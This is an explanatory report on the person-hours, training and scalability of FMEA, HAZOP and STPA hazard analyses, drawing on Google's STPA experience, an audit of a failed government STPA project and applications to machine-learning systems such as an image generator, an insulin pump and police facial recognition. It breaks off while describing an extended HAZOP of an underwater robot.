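# The effort, cost and scalability of hazard analysis for machine-learning systems

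## What work does a hazard analysis involve?

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, so that engineers can prevent it. The chemical, aviation, rail and car industries have long relied on it, and some developers now apply it to systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Analysts document what could go wrong, why, with what effect, and what the designers should change. This work consists of reading, drawing diagrams, discussing and writing, so most of the cost is skilled labour.

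The three main methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). FMEA analysts start from a list of parts or steps, HAZOP teams go through a design section by section, and STPA analysts work from a diagram of who or what commands what.

A simple example illustrates all of them. A car has a driver-assistance system that brakes in an emergency. A camera films the road, and a detector trained on labelled road images reports people and vehicles in the car's path. A report of something close ahead is enough to make the braking controller command full braking. The driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator.

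### FMEA

In an FMEA, analysts list each part or step of a system, the ways it can fail (its failure modes) and the effects of each failure. The general standard is BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of an international text that covers hardware, software and human action. (The C stands for criticality, a ranking of failure modes by importance.)

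The analysts first decide which part of the system, which uses and which losses the analysis will cover. They also decide in advance which failure modes will need a remedy. Then they divide the system into elements and write down what each element has to do and how well. For every element, they ask how it could fall short, what would detect or limit the failure, what effects it would have locally and on the whole system, and what could cause it. Finally, they rank the failure modes, propose actions and document the result.

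Carmakers follow a more detailed procedure. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) sets out seven steps that the German car industry association VDA and the American industry group AIAG agreed on: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. *The AIAG-VDA FMEA Process and Approach*, a page by the consultancy Omnex, explains that in the risk analysis the team rates the severity of the effect, the occurrence of the cause and the chance of detection. Severity carries the most weight and detection the least, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest (2020).

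The input is a breakdown of the product or process, with a statement of what each element is for. Users include design, reliability, safety and process engineers, system architects and maintainers, according to a catalogue summary of IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability*, the edition that the present standard replaced. For the industry group itself, in AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, the important point is that people discuss the design, its functions and the resulting risk, which one engineer filling in a form alone can hardly do. The output is a table with actions attached. One row for the braking system could read:

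| Element and function | Failure mode | Local effect | Final effect | Possible cause | Existing control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: report any person in the car's path in time to stop | Reports nobody although a person is there | Braking controller receives no warning | Car hits the person unless the driver brakes | Few night-time images of people in the training data | Tests on recorded night drives | Collect and label more night images; add a radar |

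### HAZOP

A HAZOP team looks for deviations from what the designers intended, whether or not a part has failed. In the lecture slides *HAZOP*, Rausand (2005) traces the basis of the method to the chemical company ICI in 1963.

The team examines one section of the design at a time. Engineers usually call this section a node, but the term in the international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), is "part". For each node, the team states the design intent, picks a parameter such as flow, temperature or a data signal, and combines it with guide words. The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", and others, such as "early" and "late", cover timing. Combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow". The team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, recommends action where it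 seems necessary, and moves to the next combination. Many combinations make no sense, and IEC expects the study leader to select the applicable ones beforehand to save the participants' time.

In the braking system, one node is the link from the detector to the braking controller. Suppose the design intent is that each detection arrives within a tenth of a second. Applying "late" to the detection signal gives a late detection. A possible cause is a processor that slows down in a crowded street, and the consequence is that the car brakes too late and hits whatever is ahead. The design has no safeguard against this, so the team asks the software engineer to specify a maximum delay and add an alarm that warns the driver when the detector exceeds it.

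HAZOP needs better design documents than the other two methods do. IEC requires an accurate and complete representation of the design before the study begins. For a chemical plant, Rausand asks for piping and instrumentation diagrams, layouts, equipment and material data sheets, and provisional operating instructions. He notes that a study would have more influence early in the design, but companies usually run it as a final check because it needs a nearly complete design.

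A hazard analysis also needs a team. Rausand's basic team for a plant consists of a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer. A secretary and a leader, who should have no responsibility for the process under study, bring the total to seven. He limits each session to two hours. The team produces worksheets that list the causes, consequences and safeguards for every recorded deviation and name a person for each action.

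### STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA with accidents in mind in which no component breaks. The STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the leg sensors produced false signals. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas argue that methods which break a system into parts or chains of events cannot find such flaws. They are advocates of their own method, and a HAZOP team that applied "early" to the engine shut-down command might well have found this flaw. Still, an analyst who asks only how each part could fail has no obvious reason to look for it.

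STPA has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The HAZOP standard defines a hazard as any source of potential harm, but Leveson and Thomas use the word more narrowly, to mean a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Brake failure is therefore a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. For the example car, the loss is injury, and one hazard is that the car slows so sharply that a following vehicle cannot stop in time.

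Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, commands (called control actions) and feedback. The driver is above the braking controller, which is above the brakes, and the detector supplies information about the road.

In the third step the analysts go through the control actions and ask when each would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

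- the controller does not give the command when it should;
- it gives the command when it should not;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

An unsafe control action for the car is "The braking controller commands full braking while the road ahead is clear and another vehicle follows closely." The statement includes the controller, the type of error, the command and the context, and the analysts add a link to the hazard. The context makes the command unsafe, since the system is supposed to give the same command when a pedestrian is ahead. Analysts keep the entry even though the driver can cancel the braking, because STPA is a worst-case method and that safeguard might not work.

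The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why the system might not carry out a safe one. For example, the detector mistakes a life-size figure on a billboard at a bend for a person in the road, because the training images contained few such figures. The controller's internal model of the road is now wrong, so it commands full braking and the car behind runs into the back, even though every part worked as built. In a scenario of the second kind, the controller correctly commands braking but a worn actuator responds too slowly.

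STPA can start from a concept sketch, because analysts need only one controller, one control action and one controlled process to begin. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written at the Finnish research institute VTT, recommends that the team include a leader who knows the method and at least one expert on the system. The analysis produces a list of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, together with the safety requirements that follow from them. In the example, one requirement is that the controller must not command full braking while the road ahead is clear.

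### When a part learns from data

All three methods assume that somebody can describe what each part does. Engineers can state the detector's purpose ("report people in the car's path") and its required success rate, but no document states what it will do with every possible image. They can easily write down the failure mode "reports nobody although a person is there", but they need tests to learn which people the detector misses, in which clothes and in what light, and they learn this only for the images they test.

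In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) analysed an underwater robot that uses a camera and a learned detector to find its dock. Using the ordinary system diagram, they could record misclassification as a cause of a crash, but the diagram had no node for examining why the detector misclassified. They therefore added nodes for data collection, labelling, data preparation, training settings and deployment, and others for the inside of the model. They then identified wrong labels as a cause of low accuracy. The case shows that adding nodes helped them find more causes, but they tested their own method on only the perception part of one vehicle and did not measure how many of those causes an ordinary team would have missed.

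The other difference is that a learned part can change while its diagram stays the same. If the carmaker retrains the detector on new images, the design intent also stays the same, but the new version may miss cyclists the old one detected. IEC advises regular reviews of existing studies for changes in the design intent or the hazards. A reviewer who compares the old and new drawings of the braking system would see no change.

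### Where the hours go

The cost of any of these methods falls into seven categories.

| Category | Work it covers | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learning the method and its terms | Teaching camera engineers what an unsafe control action is |
| Gathering system knowledge | Finding documents and questioning people who know the system | Finding out which images trained the detector |
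| Modelling | Drawing the parts breakdown, the nodes or the control structure | Placing the driver's override in the diagram |
| Analysis sessions | Working through failure modes, deviations or control actions | Discussing what a late detection would cause |
| Recording | Filling in worksheets and writing the report | Writing out the billboard scenario |
| Review | Checking the results and discussing them with those responsible | Asking the brake engineers whether the scenario is credible |
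| Later updating | Revising the analysis after a change | Reopening the detector's entries after retraining |

The methods divide effort differently among these categories. In HAZOP, much of the effort goes into sessions that everyone attends. In STPA, one person can do more of the work alone. Berger found that writing as a group slowed the work down, and proposes that the method's specialist write while the others contribute ideas and check the text afterwards. STPA can also require more training because it has its own vocabulary. Berger wrote a 43-page guide as an alternative to a handbook of almost 200 pages. In FMEA, planning includes a search for generic analyses of the same product family, as Quality Digest describes, and a good match saves the team some of the modelling.

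Scope affects every category of work. Berger warns that even a narrow system can lead to an extensive STPA, and suggests leaving out maintenance, reducing the number of vehicles or people, or considering only certain conditions, such as dry weather in daylight. A daylight-only analysis of the braking system would take less work, but it would miss the night-time failure in the FMEA row above.

### Weeks, meeting hours and person-hours

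A person-hour is one hour of one person's work, so a two-hour meeting of six people takes twelve person-hours. The total for an analysis is the person-hours spent in all its meetings plus the hours people work on it outside them.

Three hypothetical analyses each last four weeks. In the first, six people hold eight two-hour sessions, which take 8 × 2 × 6 = 96 person-hours. The leader also spends 20 hours preparing, the secretary spends 16 writing up, and all six people spend two hours each on review, for a further 48 person-hours in total. A single analyst carries out each of the other two, working 40 hours a week on the second and four hours a week on the third.

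| Analysis | Elapsed time | Meeting hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of six | 4 weeks | 16 | 144 |
| One analyst, full time | 4 weeks | 0 | 160 |
| One analyst, four hours a week | 4 weeks | 0 | 16 |

All three analyses took four weeks, although the largest took ten times as much work as the smallest. Figures in hours can be ambiguous too. The first analysis had sixteen hours of meetings and the third took sixteen hours in total, but the first took nine times as much work. Converting meeting hours into person-hours requires knowing how many people attended and what they did between meetings. Converting weeks requires knowing what share of each week every person spent on the analysis. Elapsed time also depends on how often the team meets. If the team of six met once a week instead of twice, its sessions would be spread over eight weeks but still take 96 person-hours.

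## How many people and hours has hazard analysis taken in established industries?

Aircraft makers and airlines have used STPA for more than ten years, but accounts of their work rarely include the hours spent. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists 60 examples from manufacturers, airlines, air forces and universities. For each example, it describes how the analysts used the method or what they found, and it sometimes adds that the work was quick or cheap, but it never gives person-hours.

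Google has been more open about its effort. Since 2021, its site reliability engineers have given figures for several pieces of STPA work, in units ranging from hours to months. These engineers mostly try to prevent outages, lost data and wrong information rather than injuries, so their figures are only a loose guide to the effort of analysing a car or an aircraft.

### What Google spent

Google's first pilot of STPA took two engineers five months of part-time work. Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas of MIT described it in *STPA at Google* (2021). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites their account as evidence that a company can start small. According to Mylius, the engineers found defects, and fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

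"Part-time" could mean a wide range of hours. Five months contain about 22 working weeks, so the pilot took about 180 person-hours if each of the two engineers spent four hours a week on it, and about 880 if each spent 20. It is also unclear whether the five months include the time the engineers would have needed to learn the method, since this was the company's first STPA.

By December 2024, Google's engineers had analysed some of the company's most complex systems. Writing for USENIX, a computing systems association, they put the effort at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", which they considered relatively little. That could mean 80 person-hours (two weeks) or 400 (ten weeks), so the figure is hardly more precise than the one for the pilot. Across all the analyses they found hundreds of scenarios, and they addressed some with quick fixes and others with planned engineering projects.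 The estimate probably doesn't include the work on those projects.

In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a smaller analysis that he and some colleagues did of a planned program for Google Maps. The program was to read a file of road closures, compare it with the previous file and update the map with any changes. The developers thought the design was simple and were ready to go ahead. Klein asked them for an hour and a half. They found about three gaps in that time, and the developers asked for another session. In total, five engineers spent about 27 person-hours and found seven design flaws.

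One of the flaws could have left a road closure off the map permanently. The program would compare each new file with the previous one and add any closure that was new. If it failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no difference, because the closure was already in the earlier file. Google would then keep sending drivers down a street closed for a parade. The engineers found this flaw by asking how the program could fail to add a closure when it should, which is the first of STPA's four questions about a control action.

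The 27 hours include the corrections, which only required the engineers to rewrite the design document because nobody had written any code yet. If all five attended both sessions, and the second was as long as the first, the meetings took 15 person-hours, leaving 12 for everything else. The total presumably excludes the time Klein had spent learning STPA.

The 27 hours also cover only about a fifth of the control structure. Engineers at Google rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first fifth. At the same rate, the full analysis would have taken about 135 person-hours, or a little over three engineer-weeks. That agrees with the description from 2024, but the estimate is rough. It is too high in that the 27 hours include one-off work such as drawing the diagram, but it could be too low if the engineers started with the easiest parts.

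Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, analysed a Google programme that selected training material on generative AI for the company's divisions. Most of the controllers in their diagram were people: leaders, the team that chose the material, and representatives in each division. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over about four months, and Ram and Holthaus put the total at about 50 hours. These must be person-hours, since three people meeting for an hour in each of 17 weeks comes to 51. That leaves no time for work between meetings, so the three either did all their drawing and writing together or did some of it in hours they did not count.

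| Google analysis | People | Elapsed time | Person-hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, from Mylius | 2, part-time | 5 months | Roughly 180 to 880, depending on their share of time | Not stated |
| Complex systems, from USENIX | Not stated | Not stated | "Engineer-weeks" for each analysis | Not stated |
| Road closures, from Google | 5 | Not stated | About 27, with corrections | About 20% of the control structure |
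| Training programme, from Ram and Holthaus | 3 | About 4 months | About 50 | Not exhaustive |

The two lowest figures are therefore for analyses that stopped early. Jeffrey Snover, Klein's colleague on the podcast, defends stopping early as a deliberate departure from the MIT approach. He says the designers of a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier have to solve every problem they find, and commercial software companies cannot work that way. A carmaker analysing the emergency braking system from the previous section would be in a position closer to that of the nuclear plant's designers. It could start with the fifth of the diagram that looked most dangerous, but it could hardly leave the rest unexamined because the first sessions had gone well.

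The published figures also suffer from selection bias. Klein and Barroso mention in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has applied STPA and related methods for five years, so Google's engineers have probably done far more analyses than they have published figures for. The people who published figures also like the method. Klein calls himself a former STPA hater who converted, and Ram and Holthaus end by urging other programme managers to adopt it. An analysis that took six engineer-weeks and found nothing would be less likely to be presented at a conference.

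### Training the analysts

Google also had to teach people the method. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes several attempts, none of which worked quite as planned.

Google started training engineers in 2021 with a class of 40, then ran sessions based on existing course material. The engineers found stories such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander interesting but did not see how they applied to pure software. Holthaus and his colleagues then developed a workshop on the control structure alone. Diagrams at Google typically have only 10 to 15 boxes, but two days were not enough to teach people how much detail to include. The seven participants in the first workshop each brought a different software system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

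One-hour courses on each step of STPA and a three-day workshop on the whole method followed. The first workshop filled within days, but only about half of the registrants attended. Attendees enjoyed it, but most did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

Holthaus gives no cost for any of this, but the participants' time is easy to estimate. At eight hours a day, a three-day workshop takes 24 hours of each participant's time, almost as much as the entire road-closure analysis took. If 20 people attend and four later run an analysis, the participants will have spent 480 person-hours, or 120 for each new analyst, not counting the time of the instructors and course writers. A company that runs one small analysis would spend far more time on training than on the analysis, but one that runs fifty could spread the training time across them.

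Google's latest approach to training is a course of short recordings with homework, which people can take when it suits them. After each recording, they fill in a template for their own system, and an expert joins later. Holthaus hopes some of the training hours will also count as analysis hours, but the course was unfinished when he wrote.

Other companies disagree about how hard STPA is to learn. In Thomas and Van Houdt's list, a team at the defence company BAE found that STPA needed less training than other techniques and that people outside the safety profession could understand it. L3Harris, another defence company, had difficulty training people without expert instructors. Both could be right, because following an STPA takes much less skill than leading one. Thomas and Van Houdt typically expect the leader, whom they call a facilitator, to have years of experience with large, successful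 projects. They also report that people already proficient in another method often need special training to switch, while system engineers, software engineers and human-factors specialists tend to learn quickly.

### A multi-year project that went wrong

Much of the effort put into hazard analysis can be wasted, as one government project shows. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, March 2026) describes an audit of the project. The government had paid for several years of STPA work on an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the sponsor was not getting what it expected and wanted to know whether to continue, change course or pause.

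The auditors reviewed the diagrams, hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios, and interviewed the team and the programme office. They then scored the project against SAE J3307, a standard that defines what an analysis must contain to count as a compliant STPA. They rated each of 70 items from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed").

| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
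| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The project thus earned 12 of a possible 204 points. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but had not done most of the activities the standard requires. Thomas and Young give three causes: the team had no experienced facilitator, its members had no formal STPA training, and nobody had written an implementation plan setting out who would take part, who would review the results and how to check their quality.

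The score looks worse than it should because SAE published the standard only in March 2025, a year before the presentation. Thomas and Young point out that the team did much of its work before then and could not have followed the standard. But the date explains only part of the result, since the STPA handbook had described the method's steps in 2018.

The auditors also have an interest in their diagnosis. Thomas helped to develop STPA and teaches it, and Young created a version of it for security and consults. They recommend training, a facilitator and, for important projects, certified practitioners, all services that people like them supply. They argue that without the standard, stakeholders might have concluded that STPA does not work. The audit cannot rule out that conclusion, because it shows that the team did not follow the method, and nobody knows whether the sponsor would have been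 satisfied if it had. A sceptic could add that if a talented team can spend years on STPA without learning to do it properly, the method is expensive for an ordinary organisation.

Either way, the lack of guidance wasted a lot of time. People with less at stake also see a need for a facilitator. Berger's guide recommends a leader who knows the method, and Google's trainers expect their students to need an expert's help. Thomas and Young's own model begins with two to five days of teaching, followed by a first project with a facilitator and regular reviews. They say a US Air Force team went through these steps in one to two weeks before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI. Teaching ten engineers for five days takes 400 person-hours, which is as much as they would waste in each week of full-time work without knowing what they are doing.

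Thomas and Young do not give the team's size or hours, so the project cannot be compared directly with Google's. A figure such as "several years" or "27 hours" is also of little use without a description of the result. The Google Maps engineers corrected seven flaws and stopped after analysing a fifth of the diagram, while the government's contractors worked for years and ended up with an audit.

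### Does STPA cost less than the older methods?

In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has required much less time and far fewer resources than traditional methods, in which they include HAZOP and a form of FMEA. Their only support is a footnote to the website of MIT's STPA workshops, which doesn't name a particular talk.

Some of those talks appear in Thomas and Van Houdt's list for the FAA. L3Harris reported in 2020 that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques. In 2014, Boeing engineers judged the standard techniques more complex and costly than STPA, and in 2019 others at the company called STPA more efficient. A team at Beihang University in China, with little money or experience of the standard methods, found STPA more cost-effective for a cheap remotely piloted aircraft. Several organisations therefore share the impression that STPA is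 economical, but outsiders cannot check it without hours, team sizes or a description of the scope.

L3Harris comes closest to a measurement, but it reports a speed rather than total hours. Suppose a team using an older method finds one hazard an hour and stops after 20 hazards, while a team using STPA finds six an hour and stops after 150. The STPA team worked six times faster but took 25 hours instead of 20. This could easily happen, because Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and much more. Each extra finding takes time to write down, review and resolve. The two teams may also be counting different things, since "hazard" has a narrower meaning in STPA than in HAZOP.

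A fair comparison of effort would require teams with similar experience to analyse the same system to the same depth and record their hours. An MIT comparison from 2020 came close. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis (which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it) to the same cooling system, without knowing about past operational incidents. Only the STPA team found the design flaws behind those incidents. Thomas and Van Houdt report what each method found but not how long each team took.

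Other comparisons are less suitable because STPA came after the standard analysis. At Rolls-Royce, for example, analysts applied STPA to an aircraft engine control system that had already passed its safety reviews and flown in tests for two years. They found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, which is a strong result for STPA's ability to find problems. The hours are not known, but they would probably understate the effort STPA requires, because the analysts had a finished design and existing documents, and the earlier team had already gathered much of the system knowledge.

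A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the case. The team that Rausand recommends for a HAZOP has seven members and meets for two hours at a time, so each session takes 14 person-hours. The time spent in sessions is then:

person-hours in sessions = (number of nodes ÷ nodes per session) × 14

With 20 nodes and a pace of two nodes per session, the team needs ten sessions and 140 person-hours, plus time for preparation and writing. This is close to the 135 person-hours estimated above for a complete analysis of the road-closure program. At four nodes per session the HAZOP takes 70 person-hours, and at one node per session it takes 280. These paces are hypothetical, and a chemical plant differs from a mapping program, but a plausible change in pace is enough to change which method takes fewer hours. A company could also understate the effort of STPA by comparing a fifth of an STPA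 with a whole HAZOP. Google spent 27 person-hours on that fifth, which would cover slightly less than two sessions of Rausand's team.

Thomas and Van Houdt surveyed specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation organisation and NASA. The specialists described traditional approaches as heavy and burdensome for industry and saw an opportunity to reduce costs with methods like STPA. But they had tried STPA only in workshops and small projects, and Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the evaluation was not designed to apply it to a full certification project. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, the FAA evaluation, the account of Google's pilot and the 2026 audit, so these sources are not independent of one another.

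For a company that needs a regulator's approval, whether STPA can replace the older analyses may matter more than how many hours it takes. The aircraft maker Embraer successfully proposed STPA as an alternative way to comply with a security standard. The helicopter maker Bell used it alongside the standard civil and military safety processes for a future aircraft. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the FAA still has no guidance for companies that want to base a submission on STPA, so most applicants will probably have to do as Bell did and pay for STPA on top of the older methods, even if it takes fewer hours than any of them.

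## What effort has been reported for machine-learning systems?

Researchers who apply hazard analysis to machine learning usually want to show that a method works on a new kind of system. They describe their findings in detail but seldom mention how long the work took.

Accounts of seven systems from four teams show the pattern. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a text-to-image generator, a hospital sepsis alarm and an automatic insulin pump. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a score that predicts misuse of prescription drugs and to facial recognition for the police. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the US Air Force's use of STPA on an aircraft flown by neural networks. Qi and colleagues used an extended form of HAZOP to analyse the seventh system,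 the underwater robot from the first section.

| System | Method | Team | Time | Items found | Real or notional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image generator, from Rismani and colleagues | STPA | One lead analyst, with feedback from three co-authors | 10 to 12 hours of the lead analyst's time for one scope | 47 unsafe control actions in three scopes | Notional, typical of real products |
| Sepsis alarm, from Rismani and colleagues | STPA | One lead analyst, two experts, two advisers | Not reported | 33 unsafe control actions in three scopes | Real, but clinicians do not yet act on it |
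| Insulin pump, from Rismani and colleagues | STPA | Three analysts | Regular meetings over seven or eight months, hours not reported | 17 unsafe control actions in the first of three scopes | Real research project, not in use |
| Uncrewed aircraft, from Thomas and Young | STPA | Not reported | About 1 to 2 weeks, training included | Not reported | Real |
| Prescription-risk score, from Jatho and colleagues | STPA | Seven | Not reported | 11 hazards | Notional, modelled on real systems |
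| Police facial recognition, from Jatho and colleagues | STPA | Five | Not reported | 21 hazards, 32 unsafe control actions | Notional, modelled on a real system |
| Underwater robot, from Qi and colleagues | Extended HAZOP | Not reported (five authors) | Not reported | 27 worksheet rows in published extracts | Real research project |

Effort figures are available for two of the four teams, one in hours and one in weeks, but neither is a total in person-hours. For the prescription score and the facial recognition system, only the size of the team is available, which doesn't show how much time the analysis took.

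The table has no row for FMEA. Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models and found STPA the more structured way to look for sources of harm. But they report hours only for STPA, so their comparison doesn't show which method takes less work on a learned system.

### Ten to twelve hours for one scope

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description. Some artists use one for storyboards, the rough sketches that show a client how a video will look. Rismani and colleagues analysed a typical generator that they put together from several sources, rather than any one company's. They consulted artists and experts who develop such models, through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. They also used public documents, including a description of how the developers of a model called Parti prepared its training data.

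They then carried out three separate analyses. The first covered the preparation of the training data, the second the assembly of a public demo from several models, and the third a filmmaker's use of that demo for a client.

The analysis of the training data began with six losses, including loss of creativity, diversity and reputation, and three hazards, one of which was a training set that contains harmful content. The control structure had three controllers: a responsible-ML team that handles ethical and legal questions and sets requirements for the data, a product team that designs the filters and chooses their thresholds, and an automated filter that removes images. The lead analyst examined four of the six control actions in the diagram and found 22 unsafe control actions.

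One unsafe control action is that the responsible-ML team sends its filtering requirements too late. In the loss scenario, the team has too many reviews to do at once, so the product team goes ahead with outdated filters and harmful images end up in the training set. This can happen without any software malfunction. Other unsafe control actions involved filters that are too strict and remove a disproportionate share of the data, for instance because their designers assumed that everyone writes in English.

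The lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours "implementing the STPA process on one scope", which could mean each of the three scopes or only one of them. If each took that long, the total was 30 to 36 hours for 47 unsafe control actions, or about one and a half per hour. That total includes the time for the diagrams and loss scenarios.

The hours apparently exclude the interviews and the workshop, which Rismani and colleagues describe as inputs to the process. They also exclude the time of the three co-authors who commented on drafts. Nobody has said how long the interviews were. If each lasted an hour and had one interviewer and one interviewee, the eight interviews would have taken 16 person-hours. A two-hour workshop with 15 participants and one organiser would have taken another 32. Divided among the three scopes, the total is 16 person-hours per scope, more than the lead analyst spent on the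 STPA itself. A company analysing its own product could save some of this time because its staff would already know part of what the interviewees had to explain.

### The sepsis alarm and the insulin pump

The other two cases from Rismani and colleagues concern medical devices, and the preparation for them was very different.

The sepsis alarm estimates the risk that a premature baby will develop a serious infection after its first week of life. It uses linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. A hospital in the Netherlands runs it in the background, but clinicians do not yet use its output. The lead analyst prepared by talking to two of its developers and reading their publications. The analysis identified nine unsafe control actions in data collection, twelve in model development and twelve in clinical use.

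For clinical use, the analyst had to draw two control structures for the same software. If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, they are at the top of the diagram and there are two main control actions. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm is above them and there are three. A hospital that has not yet chosen between these policies must therefore either choose first or do some of the analysis twice. The analyst left out nurses and parents to keep the diagram simple, although both would probably be involved.

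The insulin pump uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. It chooses the size and timing of each dose from the readings of a glucose sensor. The first scope covered only two hazards, too large a dose and too small a dose. The lead analyst and two experts in reinforcement learning examined four control actions and found 17 ways they could be unsafe. They also listed seven loss scenarios, such as a badly designed reward or a sensor that takes readings too rarely.

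The time Rismani and colleagues spent is hard to work out. The main text describes monthly meetings for eight months, but according to the supplement, the three analysts met "on a bi-weekly basis" from February to August 2023, which is seven months. If each meeting lasted an hour, eight monthly meetings would have taken 24 person-hours. Meeting every two weeks for about 30 weeks would have taken 45, and meeting twice a week, which "bi-weekly" can also mean, would have taken 180. The supplement also mentions two analyses, while the results cover three scopes. These discrepancies don't affect the findings, but they show how little one can learn about effort from a study that wasn't designed to measure it.

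### One to two weeks for an aircraft

In July 2023, the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron conducted the first flight test of a large uncrewed aircraft, an XQ-58A, flown by machine-learning agents. The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. According to Bowers and Thomas, the agents received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about external objects, and computed what to do next. The squadron applied STPA before the flight.

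Thomas and Young's figure of one to two weeks covers the steps they recommend for a first project, including the two to five days of teaching. The steps end with presentations to the people who have to act on the results, explaining the value of each finding and what it would have cost to fix the problem later. The figure therefore seems to include training and reporting, unlike the 10 to 12 hours for the image generator.

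Training left the team five to eight working days for everything else if the project took two weeks, and zero to three if it took one. The analysis must have been quick, though Thomas and Young do not say how many people worked on it or whether they worked full time. Three people working full time for one week would have spent 120 person-hours. Six people working full time for two weeks would have spent 480, including 96 to 240 on training.

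A test flight is also easier to analyse than regular service. The testers choose the airspace, weather and manoeuvres, and they can stop the test. An airline or air force flying such an aircraft every day would have to consider many more situations. Thomas co-wrote both accounts, so the squadron's own record of its hours would be useful.

### Two systems reconstructed from public documents

Jatho and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School had no direct access to either of the systems they analysed, so they had to work out from documents how each one operates.

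Every American state monitors prescriptions for drugs such as opioids. Jatho and colleagues confirmed that 27 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) use machine learning to score each patient's risk of misuse. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when they write or fill a prescription. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert reconstructed a typical system from user manuals, legal references, training documents and earlier research.

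They reduced more than 30 possible losses to five categories, including death or injury and harm that falls more heavily on some groups of patients. They then listed 11 hazards. Their most important finding was that states introduced the score to reduce addiction and overdoses, but its designers trained it to limit the illegal supply and abuse of prescription drugs. Patients whom doctors turn away because of a high score may buy more dangerous drugs on the street, so the score could lead to more deaths even if it does what it was trained to do.

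Jatho and colleagues point out that this problem came up in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to identify it. The apparent saving is considerable, but it may partly reflect prior knowledge, since they cite the earlier work and a team that already knows about a problem will find it faster. A fair test would need analysts who had not read that work.

For the second system, four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert studied facial recognition in criminal investigations. Their sources included patents, company descriptions and government testimony, and they had limited access to the system for evaluation. They concentrated on decisions that developers make before the police use the software, and identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. One unsafe control action is failing to set measures of success that account for social harm.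 Developers may then be satisfied with 99.9% accuracy, although a search of all 5.4 million adults in New York would misidentify about 5,400 of them.

Jatho and colleagues give no hours, but they describe what took time. The team easily produced long lists of hazards, then kept merging and revising them in every later step. Analysts could also spend "considerable time" deciding how much detail to include and what to treat as a controller. Jatho and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of an ordinary specification for a learned system, which meant the team had to write a kind of specification as it went along.

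Rismani and colleagues similarly found that the first step of STPA, in which analysts choose losses and boundaries, needed substantial reinterpretation for machine learning, while the third step, finding unsafe control actions, needed very little. Much of the extra work for a learned system thus seems to come before analysts identify any unsafe control actions, so a count of those actions would miss the team's early progress.

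Part of this work came from the choice of losses rather than from machine learning itself. Both teams included social harms such as unequal treatment and loss of privacy, which people disagree about more than they do about a crash. The first scope of the insulin pump analysis, which had two hazards that concern only the dose, was much simpler to set up. A company that analyzes only physical injury can expect to spend less time on the first step, but it would miss most of what Jatho and colleagues found.

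### Eleven nodes for a robot's vision

Qi and colleagues divided the underwater robot into 11 nodes: three for the whole robot, six for the life cycle of the learned detector and two for the inside of the model. They also introduced five guide words, including "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label properly.

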